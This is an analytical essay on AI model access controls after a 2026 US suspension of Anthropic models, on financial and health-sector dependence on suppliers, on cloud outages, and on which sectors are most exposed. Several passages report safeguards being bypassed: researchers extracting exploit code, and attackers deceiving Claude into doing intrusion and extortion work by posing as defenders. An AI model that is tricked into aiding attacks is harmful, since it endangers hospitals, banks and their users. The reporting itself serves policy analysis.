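Binance used its own reserves to get through its crisis, but a bank or utility that relies on an AI company's model may have no similar fallback if it loses access. Access can also end quickly. At 5:21pm in Washington on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a government order barring foreign nationals from its two newest models, and it disabled both for everyone that night.

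### From fifty partners to three tiers

When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April, it gave the model to about 50 partners, most of them American companies, according to Newswav's *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model*. On 2 June it announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries. A week later it released a new model in two forms. It gave the public Claude Fable 5, which had safeguards that blocked most hacking requests, and gave a small group of Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards.

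The order of 12 June covered both forms and also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that a narrow way around the safeguards did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. The government's letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

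Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says every other model it tested could write the same code, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. If so, attackers could still get this ability from other models after the order took Fable 5 away from defenders. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but the government offered no public explanation of its own.

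Access came back in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted a list of trusted partners from the controls, and Mythos 5 returned to some US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back worldwide the next day. At that point, Anthropic was still discussing with officials when its foreign partners could have Mythos 5. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

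Since October, Anthropic has run a single scheme with three levels of access (Help Net Security, *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*, 2026).

| Level | Who can apply | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, some individual researchers | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws |
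| Red Team Access | Companies' and governments' own testing teams, security testing firms | Authorised simulated attacks as well |
| Specialized Access | A few organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | The fewest restrictions |

Anthropic tested the safeguards for the lower levels on ten multi-stage attack challenges, giving Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each. Without verified access, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they stopped 46, and the model completed the other four. Under Red Team Access, they stopped none, and the model completed 34. A company with only Defense Access can look for flaws in its software but can't easily find out whether its network would withstand an attack by the same model. It needs Red Team Access for that, and the review can take weeks.

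In early December, Mythos 5.2 was available to vetted organisations. Companies with an enterprise contract could also use it to scan their code without joining the scheme for vetted organisations, Help Net Security reported in November. Verified security teams in the US public sector gained access through Amazon's government cloud on 30 November, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026). The June export controls are no longer in force, but the US government still helps decide who gets the least restricted models. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic and the government together vet each member of the top access level.

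### What a delay is worth

Withholding a model from the public helps if defenders use the extra time. Suppose attackers get an equally strong model L months after the first defenders do. If an organisation waits A months for access and then needs R months to search and repair its software,

months of exposure = A + R − L, whenever A + R is larger than L.

Suppose L is eight months and a power company needs five months for repairs. If the company is among the first partners, it finishes with three months to spare. If it joins two months later, as some power companies could in June, it has one month to spare. If it waits six months for the October scheme, it is exposed for three months. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April, L would have been zero, and every such company would have been exposed for five months.

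The case for restriction is therefore strong, provided that defenders get access early. It is weaker for organisations that are slow to repair their systems. In this example, a hospital that needs two years to replace old equipment would be exposed for at least 16 months, however early it got the model.

L is also hard to predict. When Anthropic announced the June expansion, it expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. By then, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on several tests, though open-weight models were further behind.

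Anthropic supports both restricting access and giving defenders wide access. It wrote in the same announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Its programme had about 200 members at the time, or one in a thousand of those who would need the tools if "hundreds of thousands" means 200,000. Anthropic also thinks governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process, and it says the June order did not follow one.

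Other companies want wide access through open-weight models. In July a coalition including Microsoft, NVIDIA, Meta, IBM and Mozilla argued that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign the first version and were arguing the opposite about Chinese open-weight models to US policymakers that week. Both sides have money at stake. NVIDIA sells chips to anyone who runs a model, while OpenAI and Anthropic lose customers to models that are free to download. The European Systemic Risk Board, which has no product to sell, also wants better access for European defenders.

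The coalition is right about single points of failure, but publishing a frontier model's files gives attackers and defenders access on the same day. A and L are then both zero, and everyone is exposed until they finish their repairs.

Giving access only to vetted defenders is a compromise that becomes riskier as the group grows. If each member has a 0.1% chance a month of letting an attacker use its account, the chance of at least one such leak in eight months is about 33% with 50 members and about 80% with 200. These leaks do less lasting damage than letting an attacker download the model, because Anthropic can close a stolen account but nobody can recall a downloaded model.

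Checking a customer's identity works better than asking what the work is for. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used an ordinary Claude product against about 30 organisations by convincing the model that it was doing defensive testing. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the model did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that a few intrusions succeeded. They add that nobody has independently verified Anthropic's account.

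### Europe's complaint

France's president, Emmanuel Macron, warned after the June order that European governments couldn't build on models that might be switched off overnight. The US government had published no criteria for its decision and at first made no exception for allies. The order was also Washington's first use of export controls to restrict access to a running model. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) worries that a series of such decisions can become a rule without any public debate.

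Losing a model for 19 days would have been a nuisance for a European bank that only wanted to scan its code. The complaint is more persuasive about the future, because a government that has cut off access once can do it again, perhaps for longer or during an attack. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation, where the US government's ability to deny others GPS was enough to make Europe build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance.

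The IMF has a related concern about poorer countries, which face the same attacks with less money and fewer specialists. Early access to Mythos did little to help them. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners*, citing the Financial Times, names 15 countries in the June expansion, and India is the only one that isn't rich. Some of the benefit still reaches everyone, because repairs to widely used software such as Firefox protect users in every country. But software written for one country's tax office or power company won't be repaired this way unless someone there can scan it.

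### What a national model could solve

Woodward and Rogoyski think almost no country could realistically train its own frontier model. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for such models. A 100,000-chip cluster, the usual unit of frontier computing, costs $3 billion to $5 billion, and the cost of a leading model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. A single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much power as Britain's main public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, which draws about 5 megawatts.

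A national data centre doesn't remove the dependence either. About seven in ten national AI projects have a foreign partner, usually an American one, and nearly all import their chips. A government that stopped relying on an American model could therefore still rely on American hardware.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend the more modest step of storing the files of a good open-weight model and keeping enough computers in the country to run it. They estimate the cost at tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A country that had done this before June would have had a weaker model to use for 19 days, rather than none. Storing the files matters because a government could also cut off access to the website or cloud service that distributes them.

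It matters how much weaker open models are than the strongest closed ones. Kimi K3, an open model that Moonshot released in July, completed the AI Security Institute's 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven. Kimi K3 is probably good enough for reading security logs, reviewing code and deciding which patches to install first, but it would be a poor test of whether a power grid could resist the best attackers.

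Woodward and Rogoyski also say that AI doesn't yet get attackers into systems with sound basic security. This claim is less convincing now that GPT-6 Astra has broken into Zero Energy, a network whose builders hadn't deliberately planted a way in. The result strengthens their case for guaranteed access to frontier models and weakens the case for relying on an older one. Their advice to put basic security ahead of training a national model still makes sense, because a country with its own model would also have to patch its systems.

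### When a bank's model disappears or changes

Banks that use AI in their daily work, and not just to scan code, may be unable to do that work if the model becomes unavailable. In a Bank of England and FCA survey published in November 2024, the three largest providers accounted for 44% of third-party AI models in British finance. The figure is two years old and doesn't measure how much each bank depends on those models. Large language models and similar systems made up only about a sixth of firms' AI uses at the time.

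Buying the same model from two cloud companies offers little protection if its developer suspends it. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5, customers on the major cloud platforms lost access at the same time because the order applied to Anthropic, not the platforms. Woodward and Rogoyski describe businesses whose work stopped midway, but mention no failures of payments or power.

A model can also change without disappearing. Fable 5 returned in July with a new filter, which blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming. The older Opus 4.8 answered the blocked requests instead. Anthropic notified users when this happened, but a tool that a company had built on Fable 5 in June could still behave somewhat differently in July.

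Unannounced changes are worse. Suppose a bank's model catches 95% of 1,000 fraudulent payments a day. If an update cuts that to 85%, missed frauds triple from 50 to 150 a day, but the bank's monitoring still shows the model working normally. If 40 banks use the same model, all 40 start missing more frauds on the same day. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) calls this silent degradation and argues that rules written for outages will miss it.

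Shelby's remedy is the AI Resilience Framework, which has five steps:

1. List every AI component that each important service relies on, including those inside software bought from other companies.
2. Rate each component by how critical it is and how easily the firm could manage without it. It is "substitutable" if another model could take over, "degradable" if staff or simple rules could keep a reduced service going, and "irreducible" if neither is possible.
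3. Set limits on wrong answers as well as on outages, and decide in advance when a worsening model counts as failed.
4. Prepare a fallback, staff it and practise using it.
5. Add up everything that depends on the same AI company, since several minor uses can amount to one major dependence.

Firms will probably neglect the fourth step most, because a good model makes the fallback look like a waste of money. Suppose a model reviews 20,000 suspicious payments a day and an employee can review 100, so a bank would need 200 reviewers to replace the model. If the bank's written plan says "manual review" but it has kept only 30 reviewers, Shelby would call that fallback fictional, because they could review only 3,000 payments on the first day and would leave 17,000 people or businesses waiting.

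The third step is difficult when the model belongs to someone else, as Shelby acknowledges, because the bank can't see inside it and the version may change without warning. The bank can partly solve this by testing the model every morning on cases with known answers. With 400 past frauds, the drop from 95% to 85% would raise misses from about 20 to about 60, which staff would notice the same day.

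The framework is a sensible checklist, but its only evidence is three invented examples, so nobody yet knows whether firms that follow it recover faster. Like the action plans the ECB requested from banks, it deals with one firm at a time. A utility could follow the same steps, with engineers who can run the plant by hand in place of the payment reviewers.

### What the rules for critical suppliers cover

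The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, applies the same rules to AI systems that support financial services as to any other technology. Banks have to test these systems, report serious incidents and manage the risk from their suppliers. British rules similarly require firms to include such systems when they map their important services and test those services against severe scenarios.

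The EU and Britain also let authorities supervise critical third parties directly. The EU's first list, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. In Britain, the Treasury chooses the companies, and regulators published the rules for them in November 2024. In July 2026, Shelby wrote that commentators expected major AI and cloud providers to be designated, which suggests that this had not yet happened.

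Leaving out the AI developers may have been reasonable so far. The British test is whether a company's failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it, and a bank that loses a model for drafting reports can still make payments. Developers will meet the test more easily as banks rely more on models to approve and check payments. By then, many of the older systems and staff that could replace the models may be gone, so supervisors would do well to start including developers before they clearly meet the test.

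Supervising the cloud companies doesn't solve the problem, because in June the model was unavailable even though their services were working. Designating Anthropic would have helped only a little more. Supervisors could have asked for a continuity plan, but they couldn't have told an American company to ignore a US government order. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that governments negotiate how access is restricted, with published criteria, advance consultation and exceptions for allies. That would do more for European banks than another supervisory regime, but Washington would have to agree to limit a power it has only just begun to use.

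Both regimes also apply only to finance. A water company or hospital that relies on the same model has to turn to other laws and its own contract for protection, and in June such contracts usually offered customers no remedy.

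## Hospitals, cloud services and how the exposed sectors compare

Hospitals depend on outside suppliers as heavily as banks do. In 2024, criminals disabled computer systems at an American company that processes hospital payments and a British company that tests blood for hospitals. Both attacks disrupted care at hospitals whose own computers were working normally.

### Change Healthcare, 2024

Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of the American company UnitedHealth, carries claims and payments between insurers and hospitals, doctors and pharmacies. It handled about 15 billion transactions a year. On 12 February 2024, attackers used stolen login details to enter through a remote-access portal without multi-factor authentication. Nine days later they encrypted Change's systems, and UnitedHealth disconnected Change from its customers to keep the malware from spreading.

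Many pharmacies could no longer check what a patient's insurer would pay. Hospitals couldn't get approval for some treatments or bill for those they had already given. When the American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals in March, 94% reported financial damage and 74% reported direct effects on patient care. The association was asking the government for help at the time, and the survey didn't measure how many patients became sicker. Still, with figures that high, there is little doubt that the disruption was national.

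Small clinics had little time before they would run out of cash. Suppose a clinic earns $100,000 a week, spends $95,000 and receives 40% of its income through Change Healthcare. If that income stops, the clinic loses $35,000 a week and uses up $100,000 in reserves in less than three weeks.

Other companies offered the same service, but about two-thirds of the surveyed hospitals said switching was difficult. Most pharmacy claims were being processed again after about two weeks, while some other services took months to restore. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom and lent healthcare providers about $9 billion. Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, advanced another $3.3 billion. Loans suited this crisis better than the one at Jaguar Land Rover's suppliers, because insurers still owed the hospitals money, while the parts makers had stopped receiving orders.

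### Synnovis, 2024

On 3 June 2024, a ransomware gang called Qilin attacked Synnovis, which tests blood for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. Synnovis lost most of the software it used to receive orders and send out results, so staff switched to paper and could process far fewer samples. Full recovery took months, and the two hospital trusts hit hardest postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures.

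The attack also affected hospitals that had never used Synnovis. Doctors in London couldn't match patients' blood as quickly as usual, so they used more type O, which is safe for most people. In July the national blood service asked hospitals across England to save type O for essential cases, partly because of this extra demand.

NHS records linked nearly 600 incidents to the attack. About 170 of them harmed patients, in most cases slightly. In June 2025, King's College Hospital confirmed that one patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption, and that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing factors. It is rarely possible to say that a patient would have lived without such a delay.

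Statistics across many attacks give better evidence. The economists Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay compared Medicare patients who were in American hospitals when ransomware struck with similar patients at other times. Normally about three in 100 died in hospital, but during an attack about four did. The researchers estimated that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021.

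AI had no known part in the Change or Synnovis attacks. In August 2025, however, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, and to write the ransom demands. The criminal threatened to publish the data instead of encrypting the victims' computers. Such a leak can do patients lasting harm, but it doesn't stop a laboratory from testing blood. As with Jaguar Land Rover, the greater danger is several attacks like the one on Synnovis in the same month, because neighbouring laboratories would then have no capacity to spare.

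### Three cloud failures

Cloud companies rent out computers and software, so a mistake at one of them can halt customers' work in many industries at once. On the night of 19 October 2025, the addresses customers use to reach an Amazon Web Services (AWS) database service in Virginia disappeared from the internet's address system. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region* (2025), two copies of a program were updating the list of those addresses. One ran late and replaced the new list with an old one. The other then deleted the old list because it was out of date, which left no addresses.

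AWS restored the addresses in 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours. The system that manages AWS's servers had lost contact with many of them and fell so far behind in reconnecting that it stopped making progress, a problem for which engineers had no procedure. Running servers stayed up, but customers had trouble starting new ones. Thousands of sites and apps crashed or slowed down, including Signal and Snapchat, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage*. Khaleej Times' *UK power outage hits Google Cloud services, disrupts Revolut banking* (2026) adds that transport firms were also affected. Some customers in other regions lost a data-analysis service for an hour and a half because it checked their logins in Virginia.

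Exactly a year later, on 20 October 2026, an underground cable fault cut the main power to one of Google's three London zones, which Google keeps separate so that one can fail without the others. Haranas (2026) reports in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* that the backup generators didn't take over because of a mistake in a programmable logic controller, the same kind of device that runs pumps at a water plant. According to *Google Cloud* (2026), a German trade article, the zones that customers switched to became overloaded, which prolonged the disruption.

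Most services returned after about six hours, though ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained* says the whole outage lasted roughly eight. For several hours, Revolut's customers couldn't pay by card, withdraw cash or make transfers. Some Lloyds and HSBC customers couldn't log in, and remote court hearings lost their video system. Haranas also lists hospitals among the victims, but Cybernews' *Google Cloud outage disrupts Revolut and UK banks* (2026) reported during the outage that it was unclear whether the NHS's problems were related. Britain had already designated Google as a critical third party, according to ITPro, so supervisors could ask it for information, but they can't catch every mistake in a generator's controller.

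The Microsoft outage three weeks later originated in a defective fix that Microsoft had installed in July on the gateway servers that connect users to their email. The defect did no visible harm for more than three months. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that on 12 November nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service, and Microsoft's systems had moved traffic from Teams, its meeting and chat service, onto the same servers. At peak American demand some servers froze, the system sent their traffic to the others, and those froze too.

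Losing 14% of a system's servers raises the load on each remaining server by about 16%, while losing 80% raises it to five times the normal level. At the worst point of Microsoft's outage, more than 80% of the gateway servers in North America were unresponsive, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). Servers that engineers restarted often froze again under the waiting traffic. The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes.

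The Irish Times' *Microsoft outage exposes global reliance on core tech providers* (2026) reports that the outage caused disruption in more than 70 countries. Some NHS staff went back to paper records, pharmacies warned of late prescriptions, and some police forces had trouble with online crime reports. Okunytė's *Microsoft outage blocks chlorine warnings, sending hotel guests to hospital* (2026) reports that 15 guests at a German theme park hotel were injured after the outage blocked chlorine alerts. But the stock exchange operator Euronext kept trading and lost only some of its email, according to CFOtrends' *Digitální závislost má svou cenu. Výpadek jediného dodavatele může ochromit celý byznys*. The rating company Morningstar DBRS estimated insured losses at $300 million to $500 million, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026).

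Microsoft's outage lasted at least three times as long as Google's and reached far more countries, but it mainly cut off email, and people could use the telephone instead. Google's outage stopped card payments. The length of a cloud failure and the number of countries it reaches are therefore poor guides to how serious it is.

Telephone networks can fail in the same way. In July 2022 a faulty configuration change at Rogers, a Canadian telecoms company, cut off more than 12 million customers for about a day. Debit card payments failed across the country, and many people couldn't call the emergency services. Rogers' engineers struggled to respond because they relied on the network they were trying to repair.

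Major cloud outages may be becoming more common. Financial Express cites a tracker by the company Control Plane that recorded 18 between January and 10 November 2026, compared with 44 in the previous six years. Better record-keeping may explain part of the increase. Haranas attributes the 2026 outages mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems, and less to cyberattacks.

An outage caused by a deliberate attack could last much longer than an accidental one. In March, drone strikes damaged AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and both incidents were still open in November. Customers could not recover some of the data they had stored only there. An intruder could do similar damage by deleting data, although the large cloud companies are among the hardest targets to break into.

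### Six sectors compared

The table rates six sectors on six weaknesses. "High" always means more exposed.

| Sector | Shared technology | Lack of substitutes | Speed of harm | Slowness of patching | Lack of manual fallback | Shortage of money and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | High | High | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Power | Medium | High | High | High | Medium | Medium |
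| Water | Medium | High | Medium | High | Low | High |
| Health | High | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| Cloud and telecoms | High | High | High | Low | High | Low |
| Manufacturing supply | Medium | Medium | Low | High | Medium | Medium |

Banks and hospitals run common software and share suppliers, and cloud companies are the shared supplier. In Sweden, about one in ten technology suppliers has at least 50 contracts across more than 20 financial firms, according to the financial regulator's figures in Realtid's *FI* (2026). The regulator linked 48.7% of serious technology incidents to outside suppliers. Portfolio's *Az EKB szerint az AI felgyorsítja a kibertámadásokat* (2026) reports a European Central Bank figure of about a fifth for the euro area's large banks. That figure covers incidents that started with a supplier, which is probably a stricter test than being linked to one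 and could explain much of the gap. Power stations, waterworks and factories get a medium rating because their office software is standard but their equipment varies.

Substitutes are hardest to find where a customer has only one connection. A house has one water main and one power line, and the euro area has one main system for large payments. Moving a company's computing to another cloud provider can take months. An ambulance can usually drive to another hospital, though that hospital then gets busier. Car buyers can choose another make, but a parts maker may not be able to find another customer.

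Harm can begin within minutes when a hospital loses its systems, or when people lose power or can't make emergency calls. A water tower holds several hours of water for a town, and most people can wait until the end of the day for a payment. Factory closures usually take days or weeks to threaten suppliers.

Cloud companies can patch fastest because they run their own servers and don't have to wait for customers to install updates. The faulty Microsoft fix reached the whole world for the same reason. Banks have the staff to patch quickly, but Portfolio notes that long decision processes and regulatory constraints slow defenders down. Power stations, waterworks and factories often have to wait for a planned shutdown before they can patch. Hospitals can't easily switch off a scanner that patients need, and sometimes only its manufacturer is allowed to update it.

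Water utilities have the best manual fallback, provided staff have practised opening the valves. Engineers can operate some parts of a power grid by hand, but balancing a whole country's supply without computers would be very hard. Hospitals can keep notes on paper, though Synnovis couldn't test blood at its normal rate that way. Maersk moved most of its containers manually after NotPetya, but a modern car factory can do little without its computers. Bank staff can process only a small fraction of normal payments manually, and cloud data centres have no manual fallback.

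Large banks and cloud companies can pay for round-the-clock security teams. The power and manufacturing sectors include both rich companies and small ones with hardly any specialists. Small water utilities have very few technical staff. A hospital that spends more on security has less to spend on patients.

If low counts as one, medium as two and high as three, health scores 16 points and power 15. Finance, water and cloud services score 14 each, and manufacturing scores 12. Health deserves its place near the top, but the totals aren't a good overall ranking because they put water level with cloud services, even though one water failure usually affects one town.

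### Most exposed to what?

Suppose 1,000 small water utilities each serve 5,000 people and have a 2% chance a year of a day-long failure. On average, 20 fail each year, and 100,000 people lose water for a day. Now suppose one cloud company serves 50 million people and has a 10% chance a year of a day-long failure. On average, 5 million people a year lose service for a day, 50 times as many as lose water. If a day without water is 50 times as bad as a day without online services, the two risks are equal in expected harm. But the water failures will usually be spread over the year, while a cloud failure would affect all 50 million people at once.

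A single failure is most likely to impair the whole economy if it occurs in cloud services, telecoms or power, because every other sector relies on them and they fail quickly. Finance ranks next. It is as densely connected as cloud services and has few substitutes for its central systems, but it has strong defences, close supervision and central banks that can lend to firms in trouble.

Hospitals are the most exposed sector, in the sense that an attack on them is likely to succeed and hurt people soon. Water utilities are probably easier to break into, but their water towers and hand-operated valves give them more time to respond. AI increases the exposure of both sectors because it reduces the effort needed to attack small organisations, which many skilled criminals once ignored. Extra money for defence would therefore probably prevent more harm at hospitals and water utilities than at a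 large bank.

The sectors rank differently again by number of past incidents. Oakes, in *A systemic risk perspective on operational resilience*, cites a study in which about 25% of listed financial firms in advanced economies had a cyber incident in 2023, compared with 4% of all listed firms. Financial firms attract thieves, but they also have strict reporting rules and good monitoring, so they probably notice and disclose more of their incidents. A water utility that never looks for intruders can be breached without recording an incident.

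### Official rankings

In March 2025, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, rated electricity, telecoms and banking as both the most critical sectors and the best prepared, with cloud services slightly lower. It put health in a "risk zone" of sectors whose preparation falls short of their importance. These ratings agree with the comparison above on banks and hospitals but not on power, which ENISA regards as a relative success because the agency compares preparation with importance. Good preparation makes a successful attack on the grid less likely, but it doesn't make a blackout less harmful or old controllers easier to patch.

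Britain's National Risk Register instead scores each risk by the likelihood and impact of a plausible worst case. It gives a complete failure of the national electricity grid the highest impact level, the same as a pandemic. This ranks power above cloud services, which is reasonable for the worst case because a long blackout would eventually shut down data centres and phone masts too. The ranking is less useful for the coming year, since cloud failures are far more common than national blackouts.

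The Financial Stability Board's warning about cyber risk doesn't help rank the sectors, because the board's remit is finance and it doesn't compare banks with hospitals. Rankings that treat each sector separately also tend to understate the risk from cloud services, because a cloud failure can look like separate failures in the sectors that depend on it. When a generator didn't start and Google's London zone failed, the outage disrupted banking for Revolut's customers and court services for lawyers.
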